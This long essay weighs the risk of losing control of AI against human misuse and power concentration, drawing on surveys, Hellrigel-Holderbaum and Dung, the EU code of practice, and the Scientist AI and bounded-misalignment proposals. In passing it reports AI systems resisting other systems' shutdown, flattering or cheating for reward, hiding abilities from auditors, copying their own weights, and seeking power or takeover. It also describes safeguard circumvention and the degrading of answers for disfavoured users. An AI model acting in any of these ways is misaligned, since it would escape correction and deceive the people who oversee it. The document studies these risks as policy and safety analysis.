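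Counting specialists can mislead, however, because, as Hadshar notes, many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work on concentrated power in general. Judges who defend elections may also protect them from a politician who uses AI. Nobody has a comparable job restraining machines more intelligent than people, so alignment researchers have less existing work to build on. The comparison depends on how much ordinary work against tyranny would still help once officials and soldiers are no longer human.

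MIRI doubts that extra alignment researchers would be enough. It thinks a large, well-funded programme would struggle to identify a plan that wouldn't kill everyone. In its view, the programme's leaders would have to recognise bad proposals and be willing to reject all of them, while many people around them had reasons to oversell their work. MIRI would rather build an international "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down advanced AI projects everywhere.

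### How safety researchers divided the risk in 2020

The safety community was already divided before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett questioned people at leading safety and governance organisations, and they published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. The respondents were to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these causes was:

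- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, a scenario that Clarke and colleagues named "Superintelligence" after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence by accident, and people permanently lose theirs.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
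- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans, or make one worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The averages for the named scenarios were higher, at 15% to 18% each, so war and misuse together received at least 30% on average. The three scenarios about misaligned AI were the largest group of worries, but the median respondent gave them a combined 50% and so thought half the danger might lie elsewhere.

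The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed widely. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and 51% did so for at least two. Still, the disagreement fell short of a complete split. Typical distances from the average were between 9 and 18 percentage points, compared with about 28 if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

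Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave to a single AI quickly taking over. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may have done so because they came to expect another catastrophe first, without finding the takeover story less plausible.

The questions had a serious flaw because they counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this could include a nuclear war that well-behaved AI would have prevented had it been built in time. The researchers accepted the criticism but guessed that few respondents had thought of such cases. The survey is also more than six years old. Respondents were told to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among different scenarios, so the results don't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

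Even so, the survey counts against the claim that newcomers introduced the safety community to misuse and war. Its members already considered both plausible ways for humanity to lose its future. The community was distinctive in how much of its discussion went to misaligned AI. Clarke and colleagues noted that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents considered it no more likely.

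### How the community's emphasis spread

Organisations within the community have since given the other risks more space. Hendrycks and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, organised their 2023 overview around four causes of catastrophe. Malicious use is intentional and includes bioterrorism and surveillance that irreversibly concentrates power. An AI race pressures companies and armies to use unsafe systems or hand decisions to them, even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a laboratory leaking a dangerous model, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare with the Chernobyl and *Challenger* disasters. Only the fourth, rogue AIs, is about the difficulty of controlling machines more intelligent than people. They call AI's potential to empower malicious actors one of the most severe threats of the coming decades, but they don't rank the four causes.

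Power concentration has since become its own subject, with introductions such as 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* and Hadshar's profile for the same organisation. 80,000 Hours still ranks it below AI takeover, and Hadshar advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly, because a badly executed plan could backfire.

Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes disagreements among people who take the risk seriously. They disagree about whether to fear the head of an AI company or a head of state most. Some worry about deliberate seizures of power, while others worry about economic forces that favour a few people who never planned to rule. Several see little point in separating human takeover from AI takeover, since both are forms of concentrated power.

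A member of staff at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied that the risk from power concentration seemed equal to or greater than that of an AI takeover. The commenter wasn't sure that the community's historical focus on misalignment had held up, and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on power concentration by 2027. They also invited people with relevant plans to apply for funding. This was one person's opinion, though their team could fund work on the problem.

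Richard Ngo, a longstanding AI safety researcher, would abandon the division between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that it helps neither technical work nor governance. People misuse AI directly while it is a tool, but once it acts as an agent, misusing it will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. The result may look much the same as an AI that has chosen to do harm.

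### People who think the broader focus is a mistake

MIRI still rejects the idea that the "right" people need to build superintelligence before the "wrong" ones do, because it expects both groups to die whichever one builds it. On that view, trying to keep superintelligence from a dictator or secure it for a democracy is mostly wasted effort.

*We're all in this together*, a post on a forum where many in the community write, goes further and argues that the future depends almost entirely on which of two engineering problems someone solves first, not mainly on power, politics or economics. In its view, everyone dies if people learn to build superintelligence before they learn to align it, and everyone gets utopia if they learn to align it first. The post regards people who make extinction more likely as confused about the consequences of their work, not as villains who want to kill everyone.

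The claim about utopia is the weak point because it assumes that the people in charge would align the AI with everyone's interests. They may intend a good life for themselves and obedience from everyone else. MIRI's objection to the broader focus avoids this difficulty by assuming that nobody will solve alignment in time. But a scientist who thinks there is even a moderate chance that someone will solve it has to care about who that is.

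## When reducing one risk raises another

If somebody solves alignment, the solution will also work for people who want to rule others. Making an AI takeover less likely could therefore make a takeover by humans more likely. Restricting access to AI involves a similar tradeoff, because keeping a model from terrorists usually means that only a few companies or governments control it.

### The alignment dilemma

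In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung examine the first conflict. They imagine AGI that pursues goals and could dominate humanity if it tried. If it is misaligned, it would have a reason to try, because power helps with almost any goal.

If the AGI is aligned with its operators, they could order it to help them dominate humanity. This half of the dilemma builds on Simon Friederich's 2023 argument that people with a monopoly on aligned AGI might have far more power than any existing technology provides. Giving AGI to many operators wouldn't remove the danger, because any one of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call all of this misuse, so their term covers dictators as well as terrorists.

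### Objections to both halves

Sharadin, a philosopher whose work Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, doubts that a misaligned AGI would want extreme power. A moderate amount might serve most goals just as well, and trying to take over the world has downsides. The AGI might also do better with methods suited to its particular goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover might have few downsides for a sufficiently superior AGI. They also distinguish goals with limits, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which more power would always help achieve. They expect companies to have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals.

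Another objection is that AGI might not have a consistent goal. Training might instead produce a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that anything worth calling AGI could probably do it, and a system that plans would find power useful. Even a system that doesn't plan might have learned habits of seeking power if they worked during training.

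These replies make a takeover credible but don't show that it is likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim that they do. They accept that a misaligned AGI might be less dangerous if it had limited goals or only loose habits. Barak observes that today's models mostly fail in ways related to their task, which is some evidence for this milder kind of misalignment, though those models may be a poor guide to AGI.

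The main objection to the other half of the dilemma is that an AGI could be aligned with everyone. If it served every being whose interests matter morally, it would have no outsiders to harm, so the meaning of "aligned" doesn't imply danger from people. In practice, though, whoever trains the AGI chooses whose interests it serves, and someone else may later retrain it.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to run a dictatorship. Another might follow a terrorist's instructions well enough for one catastrophic attack and still be liable to turn on humanity later. Both risks depend heavily on whether an AGI's goals adapt when its operator's wishes change. A dictator would need an AGI that adapts for years. One with fixed goals would be less useful but could gradually become misaligned.

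Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that how much alignment raises the risk of misuse is an empirical question. Suppose, with invented figures, that better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 8% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 4% to 10%. If only one of these can happen, the total risk falls from 24% to 18%. But if the chance of a takeover started at 5% and fell to 2%, the same increase in misuse risk would raise the total from 9% to 12%. Nobody has measured these risks for AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods may be worth using even if they always make misuse more likely.

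### Which alignment methods could help the wrong people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI's answers, and the developer trains the AI to give the kind people prefer. Constitutional AI is similar, but an AI compares the answers using written principles. Both methods aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that helpfulness and honesty add to the danger of misuse, because a model that gives accurate, useful answers can also give them to someone planning a poisoning.

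Training a model to be harmless is supposed to prevent misuse, but users regularly find prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a neural network that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it to make the model more honest. The same method could make the model more deceptive or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which ordinary chatbot users lack but the developer has, as does anyone who has stolen the weights or downloaded an open-weight model.

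A more basic difficulty is that making an AI corrigible can also make it easier to misuse. If people can correct its goals, they have a chance to fix a mistake before it becomes a disaster, but a general who gained control of the AI could also change its goals to support a coup. An AGI that firmly resisted such changes would be harder to misuse but also harder to repair.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety research could avoid much of this conflict. Robustness research is meant to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, which would make the AI harder for users to trick. AI control is meant to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to subvert its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want researchers to look for ways to prevent a takeover that don't give anyone precise control over what an AI does.

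Robustness is less reassuring when the threat is the AI's owner. A robust model that had learned to obey a dictator would do so reliably, and the dictator's opponents would have more trouble tricking it. AI control has a similar limit, since the owner decides what counts as harm.

Their case against current alignment methods also gives safety researchers a weaker reason to stop working on them. Companies would develop much of this training even if nobody feared a takeover, because customers won't pay for unhelpful models. A researcher who improves it may add little to the danger from dictators. The concern is more serious for methods that companies wouldn't otherwise develop, especially those that give a developer finer control than its customers need.

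### The dispute over open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the user can also connect the copy to other tools and pass it on without telling anyone.

Publishing the weights also has benefits. People can run the model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and depend less on a few suppliers. Outside researchers can study it closely. For example, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his own nonprofit, LawZero, planned to fine-tune an existing open-weight model with his Scientist AI method, to see whether it became less deceptive without becoming less capable. If every developer kept its weights secret, a small nonprofit could do such work only with a company's permission or by training its own model.

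Open weights can reduce the risk of loss of control by helping independent researchers study alignment, but they can also increase it by allowing someone to remove a model's safeguards and run it unchecked. Their effects on misuse and concentrated power are clearer. They increase the risk of misuse by helping attackers, and they reduce the risk of concentrated power by making it harder for a few companies to control everyone's access.

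Both effects are smaller at the frontier than they first appear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It therefore predicts that misuse of these models will come mainly from well-resourced actors. The same obstacle would stop most citizens from running the models to monitor a government. Compressed versions need less computing power, so the obstacle may not last for any particular model, but by then the leading companies will probably have better models.

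Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. With a gap that small, customers can switch to an open model if a company raises its prices or cuts them off. But open models may still be too far behind to stop a company that has automated AI research from extending its lead.

One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already allow. OpenAI considered this in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI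 did about as well, so a determined attacker already had alternatives. OpenAI concluded that the release could still add some biological risk, and went ahead.

That reasoning can justify a long series of small increases in risk. If each of 20 releases made a catastrophe 3% more likely than the one before, it would be about 80% more likely after the last release than before the first. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up. But a developer that holds back may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar model the next month.

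Developers can release some models and withhold others, though the dispute often treats the choice as all or nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in capability even among the ten most downloaded open-weight models. It argues against treating them all alike and for requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release powerful models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would similarly keep weaker models open and withhold only the most dangerous. This seems sensible, because most of the benefits for small businesses and minority languages don't require the most advanced model. Such a policy does much less to prevent concentrated power, because the models that stay closed are the ones a would-be ruler would most want sole access to.

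Technical safeguards might eventually make the choice easier. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that researchers have studied reliable defences less for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that open-weight models can be attacked in more ways. Developers can at least test before release how a model behaves after deliberate tampering.

### Three answers to who should have access

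Barak would restrict access only to reduce specific, measurable risks. On Windows on Theory, he opposes broad restrictions based on hypothetical dangers. He would have companies keep their best models available to the public and rely on refusals and monitoring. In cybersecurity, he thinks giving defenders AI matters at least as much as keeping it from attackers.

He also argues that if a company trusts a model enough to use it for national security or to train its successor, it should be able to make the model safe for the public. Those private uses are the riskiest, and failures are easier to miss when few people are watching. This is a good argument against reserving a model for secret government work on the grounds that it is too dangerous to share. It is less convincing about misuse, because a company can vet a hundred engineers much more thoroughly than a billion users.

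Barak's approach gives up some privacy. Some AI services keep no record of what their customers do, and he thinks this could become a problem once models can help create powerful weapons. He would let AI monitors, but not humans, read the data, and the monitors would report only what a clear specification allowed. That would protect people from curious employees, but a government that controlled the specification could use the monitors to look for dissidents. Waiting until a risk is measurable also offers little protection from an AI that hides its abilities.

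Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more worried about who controls frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons but opposes letting a few companies decide who can do advanced research. His example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide.

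He wants a "research commons" where universities, companies and the public sector would share top researchers, advanced models and huge amounts of computing power. He compares it to the early internet, which grew on open protocols that no company owned. More researchers could look for dangers and correct each other's mistakes. He rejects unconditional openness, so the commons would still need some rules about dangerous work.

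Konwinski's proposal gives up some of the protection of keeping dangerous knowledge within a small group. A larger group is harder to vet, and one careless or malicious member could leak a model. The proposal might also fail to spread power very far. Konwinski admits that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, though he hopes this would push its researchers towards new methods. If it didn't, the companies would keep their lead, while outsiders would better understand what the companies were doing.

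Bengio thinks competition makes companies and countries behave recklessly. Each can gain by cutting corners on safety, whatever its rivals do, even though all would be better off if nobody did. In his December 2025 essay, he argued that the world should manage advanced AI as a global public good. He described to 80,000 Hours how a coalition of perhaps ten governments might do this. They would sign a treaty to develop AI safely, for everyone's benefit and without dominating each other. They could fund the most advanced systems and work with companies, but no single government would control the project. The coalition would ideally begin with democracies and might eventually include the whole world.

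The coalition differs from the network that Bengio proposed in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, where independent nonprofit laboratories would have done the work. Governments would now make the main decisions. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that 10 or 20 governments might jointly oppress everyone else, or one of them might seize control of the project. Government leaders might also use the project against their own citizens, and unlike company executives, they have armies.

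Bengio replied that the treaty would need a clear mission and firm commitments, and that a group could withstand one "bad apple" better than a single government could. He admitted he couldn't guarantee success. His answer works best against one leader who turns authoritarian, because the other members could resist. It works less well if several leaders turn authoritarian at once, or if the members agree to exploit countries outside the coalition.

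The coalition would also have to catch up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some independence. Bengio hopes they could overtake the current leaders with a safer and more capable kind of AI, such as his own. If that failed, they might have to race the companies using the same untrustworthy methods. Success would give them control of something immensely powerful, so Bengio's approach gives up wide access to the most advanced AI and relies on governments to restrain each other.

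Inspections would let countries that distrust each other check that everyone was keeping the agreement. Bengio thinks changes to software or computer hardware could make this possible, but says too few people are working on it.

### Which risks the EU code names

Laws and official codes show which risks governments have turned into duties for developers. The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. It applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters expected there to be just 5 to 15 of these providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's binding AI Act.

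Companies that sign it must assess four risks for each model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

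Concentration of power isn't on this list, but it is on a longer list of examples that companies must draw on when they look for other risks, alongside threats to mental health, the environment and democratic processes. A company has to consider it but may decide that the risk from its model isn't serious enough to include. If it does identify a serious risk, it must analyse that risk and judge whether it is acceptable, but it can use other criteria where capability levels aren't a suitable measure.

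The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) therefore places weaker duties on companies for concentrated power than for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Its section on manipulation covers one route to power, but someone with an army of obedient robots could take power without persuading anyone. Its definition of "use" includes a company's use of its own model, so an executive's plot to seize power could fall within the rules. But the company would have to identify that danger itself, and the executive might be in charge of the assessment.

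The omission is weak evidence that the drafters thought dictatorship unlikely. They treated human rights similarly. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts put violations of fundamental rights among the main risks, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category. The drafters explained that a developer can't know everything that other companies will do with its model. Civil society groups criticised the change as a downgrade. Political risks are also harder to test for. A developer can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but it has no similar test for how close a country is to losing its democracy.

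### Measures that help with all three risks

Protecting model weights is one of the best candidates for a measure that reduces all three risks. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model for an attack, a hostile government can use them to strengthen its hold on power, and an escaping AI might copy them to another computer. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* reflects this overlap in its definition of insider threats, which includes senior managers, disgruntled employees and AI models that copy themselves out of secure storage.

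The code also tells companies to plan for an outside attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A large state could spend far more, so companies with the most dangerous models need stronger protection. Secure storage can't stop company leaders from misusing a model they are allowed to use. Requiring several people to approve any access to the weights would help more, if the leaders couldn't replace anyone who refused.

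Outside audits can also look for all three risks. The Commission's code generally requires independent experts to test a model, and it gives some of them access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally can't delay publication of the experts' findings by more than 30 business days. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want such tests to consider misuse by the developer or a thief as well as by ordinary users. Auditors could then search for a hidden loyalty to an executive while they tested for biological knowledge and attempts to escape.

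Audits have limits, especially if a model recognises that someone is testing it. A developer could also retrain the model after the auditors leave, so continued access is more useful than a single inspection before release.

Employees may notice what auditors miss, such as a secret order from the chief executive or an unexplained copy of a model. The code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a healthy company. Its chairs thought existing legal protection was too limited and asked the EU's AI Office to create a dedicated reporting channel. The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief stole the weights or the model copied itself. Staff reporting will protect people less as AI replaces the employees who might have spoken up.

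Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a slower race between companies or states would reduce the danger of both takeover and misuse. They say similar things about clearer legal liability and about rules requiring companies to check who rents large amounts of computing power. These measures avoid the main problem with some alignment methods because they don't give anyone finer control over AI.

Some safety measures could still concentrate power. Barak warns that a pause in AI development might protect today's leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Intrusive inspections could also give inspectors too much power. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combined a pause with open research and wide access to AI. A government that can withhold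 a licence from an unsafe company can also withhold one from a company that refuses to help it spy on its citizens. Courts or other independent bodies would therefore need the power to overturn licensing decisions.

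## How the ranking changes estimates of difficulty

Two scientists can agree on the total chance of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about how much good solving alignment would do. That depends on how much of the danger comes from losing control of AI and how much from people who keep control of it.

Let q be the chance that control of advanced AI fails with catastrophic results, and let r be the chance that people cause a catastrophe with AI if control holds. Since control holds with a probability of 1 − q, the total risk is:

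q + (1 − q)r

The table applies this to two invented scientists, Clara, who worries mostly about control, and Paul, who worries mostly about people.

| | Clara | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that control fails (q) | 19% | 5% |
| Chance of human-caused catastrophe if control holds (r) | 1.2% | 15.8% |
| Human-caused part of the total, (1 − q)r | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Total risk | 20% | 20% |
| Risk left if alignment brings q to zero | 1.2% | 15.8% |

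Clara thinks a complete solution to alignment would remove almost all the danger, while Paul thinks it would remove only about a fifth. He is much more optimistic than Clara about technical difficulty, but they agree about overall difficulty if it is measured by total risk. The last row is slightly higher than the human-caused part of the total because people could still cause a catastrophe in the futures where solving alignment prevents an AI takeover.

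The value of q depends on how companies and governments act as well as on technical difficulty. It can be high for an easy problem if companies don't bother to solve it, or low for a hard one if governments make everyone wait for a solution. Paul might think alignment is extremely hard but expect the world to be careful. The total also doesn't show how hard it would be to reduce. Specialists in the Delphi study expected mitigation to reduce the risk from power centralisation by a slightly smaller proportion than the risk from misalignment. That would make Paul's 20% harder to bring down than Clara's, but the difference was too small to rely on.

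### When better alignment changes what people do

The last row of the table assumes that r stays the same when alignment improves, but r may change. If AI obeys its owners more reliably, it becomes more useful to a dictator. This is the alignment dilemma, and *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that current AI may already involve a milder version of it.

Solving alignment would reduce q to zero, so the total risk would be r. This would leave Paul's world more dangerous than before if it also raised r from 15.8% to above 20%. In Clara's world, r would have to rise from 1.2% to 20%, almost seventeen times its old value. If researchers only halved q, a rise in r to about 18% would cancel the benefit in Paul's world, and a rise to almost 12% would cancel it in Clara's. A scientist who attributes most of the risk to people therefore has more reason to ask who will use a new alignment method.

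Better alignment could also lower r. Barak argues in his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory that governments need trustworthy AI before they can use it to oversee officials, and that more predictable AI would make the world less volatile. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments would find it easier to demand proof of safety if someone had already built AI that was safe and competitive. The effect on r probably depends on who gets the solution. It may protect people from abuses of power if courts, journalists and rival companies can all use it, but if only one company has it, that company gains a more dependable workforce than anyone else has.

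### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only risks from AI powerful enough to escape control for good, so it leaves out the chance that someone uses weaker AI to make a biological weapon years earlier. Adding a 3% chance of such an early catastrophe would raise Clara's and Paul's totals to about 22% each. Solving alignment would then leave about 4% for Clara and 18% for Paul, and most of Clara's remaining risk would come from this early misuse.

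People can also deliberately cause a loss of control. If 2 percentage points of q come from people who would tell an AI to escape, better alignment might not prevent those cases, since the AI would be doing what its user wanted. The risk left after a technical solution would then be about 3% for Clara and 17.5% for Paul. So a "solved" alignment problem doesn't always justify setting q to zero.

The formula also counts each future only once, so a dictatorship that ends when the dictator loses control of the AI is included only in q. It doesn't distinguish a million deaths from extinction either. It helps show what follows from someone's beliefs, but two people who agree on q and r could still disagree about which danger matters more.

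### Misuse first doesn't have to mean alignment is easy

A scientist who ranks misuse first doesn't necessarily expect alignment to be easy. Someone who puts q at 40% and r at 70% thinks people are a slightly more likely cause of catastrophe (42% against 40%), but is also extremely pessimistic about alignment.

A ranking by likelihood sets an upper limit on q. If the human-caused part is larger, q must be less than half of the total. That puts q below 50% whatever the total is, and below 10% for someone whose total is 20%. A ranking by urgency, neglect or severity sets no such limit.

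Some people do put misuse first because they don't believe AI will act on its own. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about the risks of AI. The study first appeared in December 2025, and a revised version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break the guests' remarks into chains of reasoning and to group chains that relied on the same cause and effect. They then matched the optimists' groups of chains by hand with the pessimists' groups that addressed the same underlying question.

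One of these questions was whether the danger comes from human misuse or from autonomous AI. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk both worried about what people would do, but they drew different conclusions. In eight chains, eight optimistic speakers treated AI as a tool with no will of its own, so any danger to civilisation came from the people using it rather than from the AI itself. In four other chains, optimists saw the real danger in social and economic harms such as fraud and inequality, and considered an AGI catastrophe speculative or distant.

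Of the pessimists' 16 chains on the same question, seven were about a few organisations or states using AI to control everyone else, and three were about malevolent people using it to cause mass destruction. Truong and colleagues describe the disagreement as partly about whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous AI or compounds it. The argument in one pessimistic chain is a clear case of compounding: advanced AI is hard to control, so publishing it before anyone has aligned it could be catastrophic.

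The counts are small, podcast guests aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, and a pessimist who warned about dictators in one chain may not have mentioned rogue AI in it. The study is better evidence that both patterns of reasoning exist than of how common each is. Hinton and Bengio fit the second pattern, because both worry about misuse and also think AI could act against people's wishes. Their rankings don't imply that they share the optimists' view of AI as a mere tool.

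Truong and colleagues also compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. They found that 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. In one pair, LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought a superintelligence could never be made permanently safe. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable. Disputes like this are over how large q is, and evidence about how AI behaves could in principle narrow them.

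### Sooner is not the same as likelier

Some scientists rank misuse high because they expect it sooner. A scientist might expect a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe in each of the next ten years, then a 19% chance of losing control when much stronger AI arrives. Misuse would be the more urgent problem for that decade, even though its total chance, a little under 10%, is about half the chance of losing control. Hinton ranks misuse first mostly because it is more urgent, so his ranking is compatible with a very high q.

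When Bengio ranked the risks in April 2026, he compared loss of control with an eventual worldwide dictatorship, which he thought would be especially feasible with AGI or superintelligence. Both catastrophes need AI of roughly the same power, so neither would clearly come first, and timing doesn't explain his ranking.

### Why optimism about control can put people first

If q falls while r stays the same, human-caused catastrophe moves up the list. Bengio's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described a view he attributed to safety researchers, on which today's reckless practices carry a 50% chance of disaster and fixing the worst of them might reduce it to 10%. If these figures are taken as values of q, and r is an invented 15%, the effect is as follows:

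| Chance that control fails | Human-caused part | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 0% | 15% | 15% |

When q falls to 10%, people become the more likely cause, even though r hasn't changed and the world is far safer. So a scientist who moves from the first row to the second may not have learned anything alarming about dictators.

Bengio's April ranking fits this pattern because he based it on having found a path to avoiding unintended loss of control. His growing confidence was public by January, when Fortune (2026) reported his argument that AI without goals would be much less prone to hidden agendas and deception. He told Wiblin that his confidence came mainly from about eight months of mathematical work on Scientist AI. The ranking's value as evidence about how hard alignment is therefore depends on how good the Scientist AI proposal is.

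### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Bengio thinks both stages of ordinary training give AI goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate the writing of people, who want to survive and protect others like them. He cites experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to save other AI systems from shutdown, which he finds easier to explain by imitation than by any reward. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A system trained this way may learn to flatter or cheat because that earns rewards too.

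Scientist AI would keep the same kind of neural network and most of the same text, but engineers would label the text differently. They would mark most of it as something somebody said, and reserve a separate label for facts such as proven theorems, program outputs and scientific measurements. The system would learn to explain all of this data and to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. If many people wrote that the Earth was flat, for example, it should conclude that they believed something false.

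The system approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating its initial beliefs on all the evidence. Its developers would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which has no goals that depend on whether people use its forecast wisely.

A predictor with no goals could still make other AI safer. Before an AI agent acted, ordinary software would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. Bengio eventually wants to build agents from the predictor, by using it to work out which action would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. He would train the agent and its safety check together, because an agent trained separately might learn to find the check's mistakes.

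*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that few possible predictors do this, and that training would not favor them because it never rewards the consequences of an answer. Such a predictor would also fit the data less well.

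The proof depends on those assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare but have not measured this. They give requirements for labelling the data but no finished method. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, so the proof covers only one part of q in the formula and none of r.

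### Objections to Scientist AI

According to a summary by 80000_Hours, critics say Scientist AI might be less sound in practice than in theory, and might arrive too late to matter. Wiblin pressed Bengio on whether a system that learned from facts in mathematics and computing would work as well on psychology or politics, where almost all the evidence is what people say. Bengio replied that its answers would express uncertainty instead of false confidence. His reply addresses honesty better than usefulness, because he also expects the safety check to reject requests when it is unsure, and an agent that kept refusing to act would lose customers to one that didn't.

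Wiblin also asked why companies weren't investing heavily if the method could make AI both safer and more capable. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems. He expects training costs to be similar to today's, since only the labels and the objective would change. But his guarantees require training a model from scratch, and a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. In April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. By September it had received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This funding would cover a serious trial but not a frontier model.

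Retraining an existing open-weight model, as LawZero plans to do, would be quicker and cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Bengio thinks the result would probably still be safer than current systems. Researchers would learn more about whether the idea works in practice from that experiment, and from others on small models trained from scratch, than from the proof.

A sound method also lowers q only if the companies building the most powerful AI use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Scientist AI has a 60% chance of working and, if it works, a 30% chance that those companies adopt it in time. If adoption would cut q from 20% to 2%, the overall q falls only to about 17%. Bengio's optimism is therefore better evidence that he thinks alignment has a technical solution than that he expects humans to keep control. His April ranking makes most sense if he also thought companies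 were fairly likely to adopt the method. He did say they would have a commercial reason to use a method that was both safe and competitive.

Events since April have made current methods look worse but have not tested Bengio's own. In his September post on why AI agents misbehave, he argued that such misbehaviour could become more severe as AI improves unless developers change the principles of training. He pointed out that agents whose goals overlap have a reason to work together. Later that month, he told the Security Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions. Both statements fit the view that alignment is solvable but that the world is not yet on course to solve it.

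### Barak's case for bounded misalignment

Barak, by contrast, is optimistic about existing methods because he thinks today's models show only "bounded misalignment" and don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. He points to the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so the model could evidently carry out a long plan. Barak thinks researchers should have seen more signs of scheming by now if it came automatically with that ability.

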